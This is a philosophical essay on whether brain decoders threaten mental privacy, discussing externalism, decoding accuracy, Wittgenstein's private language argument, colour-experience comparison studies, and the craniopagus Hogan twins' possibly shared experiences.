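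The recording is equally probable whether she is thinking about XYZ or H₂O, so under the decoding rule the result depends on the prior. The prior overwhelmingly favours H₂O because she has never been anywhere near XYZ. In Putnam's own story, visitors from Earth at first assume that "water" has its usual meaning on Twin Earth. They correct themselves about what people there are talking about when they examine the lakes and discover the local chemistry.

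The relevant surroundings may be past ones. If Oscar flew to Twin Earth, his thoughts would still be about H₂O for a while, and might come to be about XYZ only after he had lived there for a long time. The engineer would therefore need to know where a person's ideas came from. This is usually easy to find out, and a decoder that prints English needs little of this information stated explicitly. If the woman and the person reading the screen belong to the same language community, the printed word "arthritis" refers to the same disease as the word in her head, even if neither of them could define it.

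*Can we read minds by imaging brains?* treats independence from background knowledge as one of several dimensions on which mind reading can be more or less proficient. A decoder whose user has to know where the woman learned English is less proficient than one whose user doesn't, but its user can still learn from it what she is thinking. This is a better way to put the point than saying that a decoder that relies on background knowledge is not really reading a mind.

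The neuroscientist Steven Rose, quoted by Rainey and colleagues, discusses a "cerebroscope", an imaginary device that records the activity of every neuron in the brain, millisecond by millisecond. He argues that even this device could not reveal that someone was seeing a red bus unless it had recorded her brain and body at least since birth, because what a pattern of activity represents depends on how that particular brain developed. Existing decoders are evidence against such a strong requirement. The picture decoder that Iyer and colleagues adapted to a new person needed about an hour of his brain data, and no information about how his brain had come to respond as it did.

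Externalism also raises a difficulty about people's knowledge of their own thoughts. Oscar can't tell by introspection whether he is thinking about H₂O or XYZ. Burge answers that Oscar can know what he is thinking without being able to distinguish it from every other thought he might have had. If so, it is hard to see why someone using a decoder must rule out XYZ to know what Oscar is thinking. Oscar does have one advantage over her, because when he thinks "I was just thinking about water", his word "water" automatically refers to the same liquid as before. But a neighbour who reads the decoder's printout in the language she shares with Oscar has nearly the same advantage. Twin Earth therefore gives little reason to think that Oscar's thoughts are more hidden from other people than from Oscar himself.

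### What the twins share

The decoder's user may, however, know nothing about the person's surroundings. Many philosophers who accept Putnam's conclusion think that Oscar and Twin Oscar still share what they call narrow content, which depends only on what the thinker is like in himself. One proposal is that narrow content is a description, such as "the clear liquid that fills the lakes around here". Another is that it is a rule that yields a thought about H₂O for someone who grew up on Earth and a thought about XYZ for someone who grew up on Twin Earth.

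Both proposals have critics. The meanings of words like "liquid" and "lake" may also depend on the speaker's surroundings. And some philosophers deny that a rule of this kind is content at all, because it is neither true nor false. But the woman's privacy doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. Even if Twin Earth had its own Leeds and the decoder couldn't tell which of the two cities she had in mind, her husband would still learn that she doesn't want to move to the place they have been discussing, which is what she was keeping from him.

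Missing context causes more trouble in ordinary cases. If a decoder printed a woman's thought as "I can't forgive him", her husband might not know who "he" was. Her brain may well respond differently to thoughts of her father and thoughts of her boss, but the decoder could use that difference only if someone had given it labelled examples of both. Her husband could still learn a good deal from the sentence, as an eavesdropper can from a remark about someone unnamed.

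Rainey also appeals to a different kind of externalism. Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. The notebook contains the address of a museum, and on the usual reading of their argument, that written sentence is one of Otto's beliefs. If this is right, a brain decoder would miss part of Otto's mind, but it might still read the rest, and someone could learn the missing part by reading the notebook.

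Externalism therefore barely weakens the claim that a signal correlates with a category, since that claim covers only the environment where researchers found the correlation. It also has little effect on identification, because the experimenter chose the items and knows what they are. It matters most for unrestricted recovery, where the thought might be about anyone or anything, so the decoder's user needs to know something about the person's life as well as her brain.

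### Ienca's diary

Even a user who knows all about a person's life sees only what a statistical model has inferred. For this reason, *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* concedes that brain imaging cannot "read" thoughts. Imaging can show that brain activity differs between tasks, and researchers then draw conclusions from the differences. Press reports tend to leave this work out. As Rainey and colleagues point out, Yukiyasu Kamitani needed 30 to 45 hours of interviews with each participant to classify a small number of dreamt objects from fMRI. The media presented the experiment as if he had simply recorded the dreams.

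Ienca (2026), in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, agrees that decoders interpret, but denies that this makes them harmless. Ienca likens decoding occurrent states, as opposed to traits, to translating or to deciphering unfamiliar handwriting. But someone who reads a private diary also has to interpret it, since he must know the language and supply what the writer left unsaid. He still violates her privacy, because he gains access to something she meant to keep to herself.

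So interpretation isn't harmless in itself. People interpret one another in every conversation and can still learn what others think. But a decoder's output, unlike a diary, may contain words that aren't the person's own. A snoop who can't make out most of a diary's handwriting might fill the gaps with what people usually write in diaries. The more gaps he fills, the less of the diary he has read. Similarly, a decoder with a strong prior may read little of what a person thinks, even if its output is fluent.

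Shirakawa and colleagues tested a picture decoder built by Takagi and Nishimoto. For each photograph that a volunteer had seen, the original procedure was to generate five images and display the one that most resembled the photograph. Shirakawa and colleagues followed the same procedure with shuffled brain data and still obtained convincing pictures. The image generator made the pictures look realistic, and the best of five was chosen using the very photograph that the decoder was supposed to recover. They conclude that recent realistic reconstructions may largely consist of sorting what the person saw into a familiar category and inventing the details. Such a decoder appears able to recover any image, even when it has obtained little more than a category from the brain data.

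Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, measure how strongly a good result supports the claim that a decoder's output carries information from the person's brain. They divide the probability of the result if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. In their example, a picture has a 0.95 probability of looking realistic if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false, which gives a ratio of about 1.06. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now be about 51% confident in the claim. Picking the right picture out of 100 is much stronger evidence. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the ratio is 90, and confidence should rise from 50% to about 99%. Sharpening the picture afterwards doesn't strengthen the evidence, because processing a recording can't add information about what the person saw.

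The 100 pictures must be hard to tell apart. If the right picture shows a dog and the other 99 show buildings, a decoder that had detected only "animal" would choose correctly. With a well-chosen list, an experimenter can give every item the same prior probability and measure how often the decoder is right. Interpretation is then no objection to a claim of identification, or to a claim about categories tested in the same way. It is a more serious objection to unrestricted recovery, because there is no list and the decoder relies most on the prior to fill gaps.

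Suppose that the printed sentence about Leeds had come almost entirely from the language model, and that the woman had been thinking about lunch. Her husband would have learned nothing about her thoughts, but he might still believe the sentence and resent her for it. She would be like someone whose enemies had forged her diary. Rainey worries about this kind of harm, which can happen without any access to the woman's mind. Ienca's diary reader does a different wrong, which the husband commits only if the sentence expresses what she was thinking.

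## Incommunicable experience and what a decoder could convey

The woman's thought about Leeds was already a sentence, so a decoder could print all of it, but much of experience isn't in words. She might remember the smell of her old flat, or feel her stomach drop when her husband mentions the removal van, and be unable to describe either. A machine that outputs words seems bound to miss whatever words leave out. How much it misses depends on which of two claims about incommunicability is true.

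### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that experience is incommunicable can be weak, meaning that some experiences are hard to put into words, or strong, meaning that every experience has something about it that the person having it, however large their vocabulary, cannot convey to anyone else. Mecacci and Haselager describe incommunicability as "a felt difference between the report and the experience", which is closer to the weak claim.

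Suppose a man tells a friend who has never eaten a lychee that it tastes like a grape with a hint of rose. The friend could perhaps then pick out the lychee in a fruit salad, but he will learn much more by eating it. So the weak claim is true of tastes. English has few words for flavours and the friend lacks the relevant experience, but handing him a lychee solves both problems. According to the strong claim, even after the friend has eaten one and the two men agree on every comparison between lychees and other fruit, neither has conveyed to the other what a lychee tastes like to him.

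When a patient rates her pain at five out of ten in the morning and at seven later that day, her nurse learns that it has got worse. He doesn't learn whether it burns or throbs, which she could easily add, or whether another patient would rate the same pain at four, which she doesn't know herself. A better scale might correct some of these faults. The strong claim about incommunicable experience is that no improvement to the scale would convey what her pain feels like.

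Only one of the two claims applies in the inverted spectrum, a case that goes back to Locke. Imagine that when Ben looks at a ripe tomato, he has the experience that Ann has when she looks at grass, and vice versa. They learned the word "red" from the same tomatoes and fire engines, so they use it in the same way. Neither has any trouble describing colours or feels that the description leaves something out, so the weak claim doesn't apply to them. But if the case is possible, Ben has never conveyed to Ann what red things look like to him, and no extra vocabulary would let him do so.

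### The sensation diary

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains an argument that threatens the strong claim and doesn't depend on technology. It targets the idea of a private language, whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, so that nobody else could understand it. A secret code doesn't count, because others can decipher it. Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, gives the example of Samuel Pepys, who wrote parts of his diary in a code that other people eventually read.

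In section 258, Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary of a certain sensation by writing "S" in a calendar on every day that he has it. The argument can be set out like this:

1. If only the diarist can know the sensation, he cannot define "S" in words that other people understand.
2. He can therefore give "S" a meaning only by concentrating on the sensation as he writes the sign.
3. This gives "S" a meaning only if it settles which later uses of "S" are correct.
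4. It doesn't settle this, because nothing distinguishes a correct use from one that merely seems correct to him.

Therefore "S" has no meaning, even for the diarist.

Most of the controversy is about the last premise. Many readers have taken it to mean that the diarist might misremember the original sensation and has nothing to check his memory against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* rejects this reading. On its account, the problem already exists when he first writes "S", because nothing he does then gives the sign a definite meaning to remember or forget.

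Law illustrates this with Wittgenstein's example of someone who points at a pencil and says "tove". The word could mean pencil, or yellow, or wooden object, or that particular pencil. Listeners can tell which only if they already classify things by kind, colour and material, and know which classification the speaker is using. The diarist isn't entitled to assume any such background. He can't even say that "S" names a kind of sensation, since "sensation" is a word in the public language. So when he concentrates on what he feels and writes "S", he leaves open what would count as having the same thing again.

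Law is not persuaded, because public language must have begun without an earlier language to provide the background. He asks why one person couldn't begin a private language in whatever way public language began. Defenders of Wittgenstein can answer that public language depends on shared reactions, such as children's tendency to look where someone points, and that the diarist has nobody to share his with. Language may well have begun that way, but it is harder to show that it couldn't have begun in any other.

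Law also objects to the idea that a sign has a meaning only if its user can check that he is using it correctly. A prisoner in solitary confinement puts an exclamation mark in his diary on days when he sees a rat. Weeks later, he wonders whether the mark stands for days with a rat or days without one, and he has no key to consult and nobody to ask. Yet he has been using the mark consistently, and if he uses it for a rat tomorrow, he will be using it correctly. This is a convincing counterexample to the demand for a check, but it has less force against the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, because the prisoner already had the concept of a rat when he chose his mark.

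### The beetle in the box

Section 293 approaches the matter from the side of shared language. Everyone in a community has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and all of them say that they know what a beetle is only by looking at their own. The argument runs:

1. Different people's boxes might contain different things, the contents might keep changing, and some boxes might be empty.
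2. None of this would affect how people use the word "beetle" with one another.
3. If something makes no difference to how people use a word, it is no part of what the word means.

Therefore "beetle", as these people use it, is not the name of the thing in the box.

Wittgenstein argues that, likewise, if a pain were an object that only its owner could inspect, the word "pain" would not name that object. He denies that a pain is related to its owner as a beetle is to the person who looks into the box, but he does not deny that people have pains.

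Madell (2017), in *Last Rites for the Private Language Argument*, objects that this ignores causes. Pains make people wince and complain. If someone's sensations kept changing while his words and behaviour stayed the same, different causes would have to keep producing the same effects, and by some miracle no one would ever discover his mistakes about his own sensations. This is a good reason to doubt that the beetle could keep changing, but a weaker objection to a permanent difference between two people's experiences, since Ben's experience of tomatoes could make him say "red" just as reliably as Ann's makes her say it.

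Even if the beetle argument is sound, it concerns only the meanings of words, so there might still be something in each box that its owner can't convey. A defender of the strong claim would have to stop treating "red" as the name of this thing, but could still refer to it by a description, such as "whatever Ben experiences when he looks at a tomato".

### Ayer's reply

Ayer responded to Wittgenstein in "Can There Be a Private Language?", his contribution to a 1954 symposium with the philosopher Rush Rhees. In *Discussions of a Private Language*, Munz (2024) credits this symposium with starting the debate.

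The reply concerns an example in section 265, in which a man tries to check his memory of when his train leaves by picturing the page of the timetable. Wittgenstein thinks this is no check, because the picture comes from the memory that is in doubt. He compares it to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. The man needs something independent, such as the real timetable.

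Ayer argues that if the man went and found it, he would still have to recognise the printed figures, and could be wrong about those too. If he asked a porter, he would have to recognise the porter's words. Yang (2001), in *Privacy, Individuation, and Recognition*, quotes a later version in which Ayer calls this "primary recognition". Ayer says everything "hangs in the air" unless the man can identify at least one thing immediately. If he can trust his recognition of a printed figure without a further check, it is hard to see why the diarist cannot trust his recognition of a sensation.

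Defenders of Wittgenstein can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry implies, that Ayer has misidentified the problem. The figures in the timetable had a meaning before the man looked at them, so he can be right or wrong about them. The diarist's trustworthiness matters only once "S" has a meaning, and Wittgenstein disputes that it has one.

Yang argues instead that Ayer treats every use of memory and the senses as if it were equally credible and stood alone. In practice, people's judgements are tied to what they do and whether it succeeds. A man who misreads the timetable will arrive at an empty platform, but nothing comparable happens to a diarist who writes "S" on the wrong day.

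If the objection to a private language is that the diarist's memory can't be checked, Ayer's reply is decisive, because public words depend on unchecked recognition as much as private ones do. But his reply doesn't settle whether the diarist ever gave "S" a meaning.

A later example, in section 270, bears directly on decoders. The diarist discovers that his blood pressure, as measured by a manometer, rises whenever he has the sensation he calls "S". He can now say that his blood pressure has risen without looking at the instrument, so "S" has a use. But other people can understand that use too, and it no longer matters whether the sensation was "really" the same each time.

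A neural decoder could serve the same purpose as the manometer for many more sensations. If the diarist wrote "S" only when his brain showed a certain pattern, an engineer with a scanner could learn to predict the entries, and "S" would no longer belong to a private language. A believer in the strong claim would reply that the engineer had learned which brain pattern goes with S, but not what S is like.

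### Captions from the brain

Most language decoders rely on brain activity that goes with hearing or producing words. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) tried to describe what people saw and remembered without requiring them to put it into words. Six native Japanese speakers each spent about 17 hours on the experiments, mostly watching some 2,000 short silent videos in an fMRI scanner. Online workers had written twenty English captions for each video. A language model turned the captions into embeddings, and Horikawa trained a decoder to predict the embeddings from the scans.

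To produce a description, the software starts with a meaningless placeholder. A second language model generates new versions by inserting or replacing words, and the software keeps those whose embeddings best match the one decoded from the brain. After a hundred rounds, the result is usually a coherent sentence.

Horikawa tested the decoder on 72 videos that were not used in training. Its descriptions were accurate enough to pick out the right video from 100 about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. The participants later read a short prompt, closed their eyes and replayed one of these videos in their minds. The same decoder, trained only on scans of people watching videos, identified the remembered video nearly 40% of the time for the best participants. These results came from averaging five scans per video, though single scans of remembered videos also produced comprehensible descriptions.

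The prompt may be a weakness, because the fMRI signal is slow and might still reflect the words the participants had just read. However, scans taken while they were reading and preparing gave worse results, close to chance for most participants.

Horikawa also repeated the analysis without the brain's language areas. Accuracy was still almost 50% for watched videos and fell only slightly for remembered ones, so the decoder was not just picking up a silent commentary in those areas. Descriptions matched the videos less well when their words were shuffled, which suggests that the decoder had captured some of the relations between things as well as the things themselves. But the videos showed ordinary scenes, and Horikawa acknowledges that the decoder may favour typical arrangements. Nobody has tested whether it would correctly describe an unusual scene, such as a man biting a dog.

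A decoder of this kind could convey something a person cannot say. The decoder produced English descriptions of what one participant saw, even though he knew little English. Horikawa suggests that the method might help people with aphasia, who have trouble producing language because of brain damage.

The words still came from other people. Horikawa had told the online workers to describe what was visible and leave out their emotional reactions, so the decoder's descriptions rarely mentioned feelings. If a video of a dog reminded a participant of one that had died, the decoder had no captions from which it could learn to describe that memory. Training it on participants' own reports might help, but those reports would contain only what they had managed to put into words. Horikawa calls the method an "interpretive interface" and denies that it literally reconstructs what is in the mind.

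The experiment also left the hard cases for the weak claim untouched, since the participants could have described the videos perfectly well in Japanese.

### Comparing one person's red with another's

A decoder that outputs pictures avoids the shortage of words, but it doesn't show Ann how red looks to Ben. If Ben's decoder displays a red tomato, Ann sees the picture with her own colour vision, so it looks to her as red things always have. The decoder learned to produce red pictures from scans of people looking at red things, however those things looked to them.

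Wittgenstein doubted that people understand the comparison between Ann's experience and Ben's. Munz discusses Wittgenstein's analogy with the sentence "It is five o'clock on the sun". We know what "five o'clock" means on earth, but this doesn't give the words a meaning on the sun. Similarly, we can know what it is for Ann to have the same experience twice without thereby knowing what it is for Ben to have the same experience as Ann.

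Recent studies make the comparison meaningful by looking at how colours relate to each other. Red is more like pink than like green, and a person can say so without describing any of the three. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) used such judgements about 93 colours in *Is my "red" your "red"?*. In an earlier workshop paper, also titled *Is My "red" Your "red"?*, Kawakita explains that conventional methods start from the assumption that the same stimulus produces matching experiences in different people, which rules out an inverted spectrum. With the new method, researchers hide the colour names and try to match the two sets of judgements by their structure alone.

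Suppose Ann rates the difference between red and pink at 2, between pink and green at 6, and between red and green at 7. Ben rates three unnamed colours, giving 7 for A and B, 6 for A and C, and 2 for B and C. The only perfect match pairs B with Ann's red, C with her pink and A with her green. If B is the colour Ben calls red, their judgements agree. But if red and green things had swapped appearances for Ben, and pink things looked the same to both of them, he would have rated pink as similar to green and very different from red. The method would then have matched Ann's red with Ben's green.

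For 93 colours, a computer looks for the matching that minimises

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

Here D_ij is the difference that one group reports between colours i and j, and D′_kl is the difference that the other group reports between colours k and l. Γ_ik is the degree to which the matching pairs colour i with colour k. The sum covers every combination of colours, and it is small when the matching pairs colours that have similar relations to other colours.

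Kawakita and colleagues found that the structures of different groups with typical colour vision lined up correctly without any labels. IFLScience's *Is my red the same as yours* reports that groups with atypical colour vision could also be matched with each other, but not with the typical groups. The method can therefore detect a difference in colour experience.

This is evidence against the kind of inversion in the example, where swapping two colours would disturb their relations to the rest, but it doesn't yet show that nobody has an inverted spectrum. Rating every pair of 93 colours would take 4,278 judgements, so the researchers compared groups instead of individuals. If one person in fifty had an inverted spectrum, and such people were spread evenly among the groups, the groups would probably still match. The University of Tokyo says the team plans to compare individuals next.

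The method also could not detect an inversion that left every relation unchanged. If Ann had rated all three differences at 5, any way of pairing her colours with Ben's would have fitted equally well. The successful match suggests that human colour judgements are not so symmetrical, but Ben might still have different experiences that stand in the same relations as Ann's. For this reason, IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* disputes that these results show that people share colour experiences. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, found that the judgements of large language models also correspond in structure to people's, but few people would conclude from that alone that the models know what red looks like.

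In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels, 15 volunteers looked at red, green and yellow rings while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Puiu (2025) reports in *Does My Red Look Like Your Red?* that the researchers trained a decoder on some of the volunteers and used it to identify the colours that others were seeing. According to the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing*, the layout of colours across each visual area is consistent from person to person.

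If Ben's eyes had been wired so that tomatoes produced the brain activity that grass produces in everyone else, a decoder trained on other people would have printed "green" when he looked at a tomato. The experiment's success makes that sort of inversion less likely among the volunteers. But inferring similar experience from similar brain activity requires assuming that the same activity produces the same experience in everyone, and anyone who believes that Ben could have inverted experiences with a brain just like Ann's rejects this assumption. An fMRI scan is also too coarse to show that two brains respond in exactly the same way.

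### Whether decoding refutes either claim

Decoding doesn't refute the weak claim, but it could make the claim less important. Engineers might record a man's brain activity as he tasted several hundred flavours, then use a decoder to find the one closest to a dish he remembers from childhood but can't describe. His wife could taste that flavour and learn more about the dish than he had been able to tell her. The flavour would still be hard to put into words, but he would have another way to convey it.

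Decoding doesn't refute the strong claim either. Engineers train decoders on public labels, such as captions, colour names and photographs, and people understand the output through their own experience. If Ann and Ben attach the same label to different experiences, a decoder trained on that label will print the same word for both. Better accuracy wouldn't change this, because the word would already be correct.

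The studies of colour narrow the strong claim. If a difference between two people's experiences affects which colours they find similar, or how their brains respond, researchers can detect it and tell others about it. Any part of experience that no one could convey would have to affect neither these judgements nor the brain's responses. No decoder could expose that part of the woman's experience, but this would not help her hide her feelings about Leeds, because those feelings affect what she says to herself and what she would choose.

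## Special access and unshareable experience

Her husband would need evidence, such as a brain decoder's output or a revealing silence at dinner, to find out how she feels about Leeds. She can know without such evidence because she has special access to her feelings. This doesn't imply that she knows more about them than he could, that her knowledge is more reliable, or that nobody else can know about them.

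### Two ways to know about a toothache

A man has a toothache and knows it because it hurts. His dentist sees a large abscess at the root of a molar on a scan of his jaw and concludes that he is in pain. She could be wrong, since some abscesses are painless. But if she is right and her evidence is good, she knows the same fact he does, in a different way. He still has special access to his pain because she can't feel it, but he is no longer the only one who knows about it.

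A decoder could have the same effect on a thought.

Special access is easy to confuse with exclusive knowledge. Ahmed defines a mental state as epistemically private if its owner knows about it and nobody else could have similar access to it, but also describes such a state as one that only its owner can know. The dentist is a counterexample only to the description. Ahmed then points out that people can tell each other about their pains, and concludes that privacy must concern knowledge that doesn't rest on inference.

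*Shared consciousness and asymmetry*, a paper in *Synthese*, gives a more careful definition in terms of reasons for belief. The man's pain gives him a kind of reason to believe he is in pain, and nobody else can get that kind of reason, from that kind of source, to believe it about him. The paper calls this difference "peculiarity", a term taken from Alex Byrne.

A method of finding out what someone believes can work only for that person without being mysterious. Byrne thinks that people often find out what they believe by looking at the world. For example, a woman looks out at snow that anyone could see, judges that it is snowing, and infers that she believes it is snowing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this inference can't be wrong, because she would not start from "it is snowing" unless she believed it. If she used the same method to find out what her neighbour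 believes, she would often be wrong, since he may still be asleep and not know that it is snowing.

On some other theories, a decoder would come closer to ending special access. Gilbert Ryle held that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, but have more evidence because they can overhear their own silent monologues. The philosopher Krista Lawlor gives the example of Katherine, who finds the words "have another" going through her head as she stands beside her son's crib. She has to work out whether she really wants another child or is only daydreaming. If a decoder printed "have another", her partner could try to interpret the same words. Only she would have thought them, and she could also consult feelings that the decoder had missed, but he would have some of the evidence that, on Ryle's view, used to be hers alone.

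### Gilead's argument

No decoder could ever breach mental privacy, according to Gilead (2014), in *Can Brain Imaging Breach Our Mental Privacy?*. The paper responds to the neuroscientist Martha Farah, who had suggested that brain imaging might make it possible to do so for the first time. Gilead's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Mental states are subjective, and only the person who has a subjective state has access to it.
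2. Brain states are physical, and other people can in principle observe anything physical.
3. Mental states are therefore not brain states, although mind and brain are inseparable.
4. Access to something in one category gives no access to something in another, even if the two are inseparable.

Therefore brain imaging can breach the privacy of the brain but not that of the mind.

Gilead supports the third premise with the example of a broken leg. The injured person may become so absorbed in something else that the pain stops, although the leg is no better. This shows that the pain is not a state of the leg, but it doesn't rule out a state of the brain, because becoming absorbed presumably changes what the brain is doing. Gilead himself accepts that all mental activity is brain activity.

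Even if the third premise is true, the fourth is doubtful, because people constantly learn about one thing by observing another. Someone who sees smoke above a wood, for example, can know that something is burning without seeing the fire. If mind and brain are inseparable, one should be good evidence of the other.

Gilead answers that no specific laws connect a person's thoughts with their brain activity. Even if a certain signal had appeared hundreds of times when someone was thinking of a white rose, it might appear today when she is thinking of something else. That is possible, but knowledge doesn't require a guarantee. A doctor who has seen a certain rash accompany measles hundreds of times can know that her next patient has measles, even though another illness could have caused the rash. Gilead also denies that anyone may infer one person's mental states from a similar signal in another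 person's brain. But the picture decoder that researchers adapted to a new person is evidence that some connections between mental states and brain signals carry over from one person to another.

Gilead borrows an image from Freud to show how much an observer depends on the subject's own report. A psychoanalyst is like a railway passenger who can't see out of the window and has to rely on a companion's description of the view. Yet a passenger with a map and a watch could work out that the train was crossing a river without seeing the water.

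Gilead concedes most of what the objection depends on. On this view, a man's wife may know his wishes and beliefs quite well, but she knows them "relationally", through their effects on the couple's shared life, and not as they are in themselves. Gilead likewise says that even an imaginary observer who knew everything about a person's behaviour, body and relationships would have no access to the person's mind.

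If so, mental privacy in Gilead's sense would survive even if everything people ordinarily try to hide were exposed. The woman in the scanner minds that her husband knows she doesn't want to move, and doesn't care whether he knows her thought as it is in itself. He can learn by inference that she doesn't want to move, so Gilead's conclusion that we have "nothing to worry about" doesn't follow.

The first premise is also stronger than Gilead's reasons for it justify. Gilead argues that nobody can transfer a subjective state such as a pain to another person, and infers that nobody else can have access to it. But a dentist can find out about a patient's toothache without feeling it, so Gilead has shown at most that pains are unshareable.

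### Counting pains

Two people who get stomach pains from the same bad meal may have the same kind of pain, but it sounds absurd to say that they share one particular pain the way two neighbours might share a car.

This could be a fact about minds, or it could follow from the way people count pains. For comparison, nobody else can sneeze my sneeze, because we count sneezes by who sneezed and when. If two people sneeze at the same moment, there are two sneezes, however alike they sound. We can know this without studying how sneezing works, and it doesn't make sneezes private in any interesting way, since everyone in the room can hear them.

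In section 253 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein responds to the claim that another person can't have my pains by asking what makes a pain the same one. If it is how the pain feels and where in the body it is, two people could have the same pain, and Wittgenstein mentions that conjoined twins might even feel it in the same place. Someone may strike his chest and insist that nobody else could have *this* pain, but stressing "this" doesn't provide a way to count pains.

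Gilead thinks that unshareability is more than a matter of how we count experiences. On this view, a person consists of their mental states, so two people with the same states would be duplicates, and a subject cannot be duplicated. But they would be duplicates only if they shared all their states. Two semi-detached houses share a wall and are still two houses, because each has other walls of its own.

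One can test which view is right by considering two people whose brains overlap. Someone who says there must be two pains because there are two people, whatever their brains are like, is applying a rule for counting, while someone who wants to examine the brains first is treating unshareability as a factual claim that could be false.

### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are craniopagus twins, meaning they are joined at the head. Few such twins survive. A band of tissue also connects the Hogans' brains, linking one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays signals from most of the senses to the rest of the brain. Grierson reports in *What does the future hold for the Twins Who Share a Brain?* that Krista flinched when Tatiana had an injection eight hours after their birth. In a 2011 magazine article, *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?*, Dominus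 describes Tatiana reacting when Krista took a drink.

*A case of shared consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) collects further reports from documentaries and newspapers. Each girl can tell where someone is touching the other, even with her own eyes covered. Tatiana can report what is in front of either of Krista's eyes, and Krista can do so for one of Tatiana's. One likes ketchup, but the other apparently tastes it too and tries to stop her from eating it. Tatiana hurt her bottom when they fell while sledging, and Krista later said that she had felt it but that it hadn't hurt. On another occasion, one twin said that her sister had a headache. When an interviewer later asked which of them got the headache, the answer was "both of us".

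They are still two people by most ordinary tests. They have different tastes, they sometimes fight, and one can be asleep while the other is awake.

The evidence for all this is fairly weak. Cochrane found no thorough first-hand scientific report on the twins, and film-makers choose the most striking scenes. The twins also say they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane suggests testing this by asking them to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud at the same moment.

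Even if every story is true, the twins may not share any particular experience. Langland-Hassan's *Introspective Misidentification* names two possibilities, Two Tokens and One Token, for what happens when Krista reports a toy pony that only Tatiana can see. In Two Tokens, information crosses the bridge and Krista's brain produces its own copy of Tatiana's visual experience. The neuroimager Peter Freed offers an analogy of this kind, reproduced in NYSPI's *Could Conjoined Twins Share A Mind?* (2011), in which the secretaries of two banks have started sharing some of their memos without asking their bosses. In One Token, the only visual experience takes place in Tatiana's brain, and the bridge lets Krista become aware of it directly.

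### Whose experience it is

Langland-Hassan uses the One Token case against the widely held view that people cannot mistake someone else's pain for their own. Suppose two people are lying under a blanket with their legs tangled. One sees a bleeding toe sticking out and says "My toe is bleeding". She may be right that a toe is bleeding but wrong about whose it is. She might also mistake an itch for a pain, but it seems she could not feel a pain, recognise it as one, and be wrong only in thinking it was hers. Following a remark of Wittgenstein's, Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1968 that such judgements about pain are immune to error through misidentification, and many philosophers regard the error as logically impossible.

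Langland-Hassan replies that introspecting another person's experience may be impossible only because of how human bodies are usually built. If introspection is a separate process from the experience it detects, then a process in Krista's brain could in principle detect an experience in Tatiana's. Merely becoming aware of the experience would not make it Krista's own. Langland-Hassan argues that it belongs to Tatiana alone because it occurs in her brain and because the link between the two brains may be too intermittent to make it part of Krista's mind. In a moment of confusion, Krista might then think "I seem to see a toy pony" and be wrong only about whose experience it was.

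Langland-Hassan claims only that someone could make this mistake, not that the twins ever have. Some people with schizophrenia attribute their own thoughts to somebody else, which looks like the opposite mistake.

One objection is that if there is something it is like for Krista to see the pony, then she is having the experience, and it is hers. Langland-Hassan answers that this assumes the point in dispute. The objection is harder to dismiss in the case of pain. If Krista felt a pain in Tatiana's foot, we would owe it to Krista as well as to Tatiana to stop it, which is puzzling if the pain isn't Krista's. Langland-Hassan replies that we can have a duty to relieve a pain that someone feels even if she doesn't own it. But people ordinarily take having a pain to mean feeling it. If Krista feels the pain, and we should relieve it for her sake, then saying that Tatiana owns it seems to mean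 little more than that it is located in Tatiana's brain.

Cochrane's conclusion that the twins probably share some experiences would also remove the error, but for a different reason. If an experience belongs to both twins, neither is wrong to call it hers. (Langland-Hassan accepts that sharing would have this effect.) Neuroscientists have found no single place in the brain where everything becomes conscious, so Cochrane infers that each part of an experience occurs where the brain processes it, and that the brain doesn't generally make a second copy elsewhere. Important stages of pain processing occur before the signal leaves the thalamus. So when Krista hurts her arm and Tatiana feels it, both draw on the same processing in Krista's brain, and at least part of the pain is a single pain that both of them have.

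This is plausible if the theory behind it is right, but other theories of consciousness count against it. On some of them, a signal becomes conscious only by interacting with wider brain activity, which the twins don't share. They might then share an unconscious stage but have two pains. Cochrane replies that these interactions could make the pain conscious without being where the pain is. No practical test could decide the matter. In principle, a scientist could try to alter what the pain is like for one twin but not the other, which would be possible only if there were two pains. But nobody can control brain activity precisely enough to do that, and trying it on the twins would be wrong.

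If such a test makes sense, "nobody else can have my pain" can be a claim about how brains are connected, which would be true of nearly everyone but perhaps false of the twins in Canada. Someone who insists that the twins must have two pains, whatever the result, is using the sentence as a rule for counting pains. The rule is harmless, but it gives no reason to think that pains are hidden.

### Special access to a shared pain

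Even if the twins shared a pain, each might still have special access to her own state. *Shared consciousness and asymmetry* considers a case in which Krista has a headache and Tatiana feels the same particular pain. The pain would give Tatiana a reason to believe "I am in pain" and a reason to believe "Krista is in pain". But the second reason depends on her having learned that when one of them feels a pain in some part of the body, the other usually does too.

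Suppose Tatiana then learned that the connection had become unreliable, so that one of them was often in pain without the other. She could no longer be sure that Krista was in pain, but she would have just as much reason to think that she herself was. Krista's knowledge of her own headache wouldn't depend on the connection either. So each girl knows of her own pain in a way that she can't know of her sister's, even if they share a single pain.

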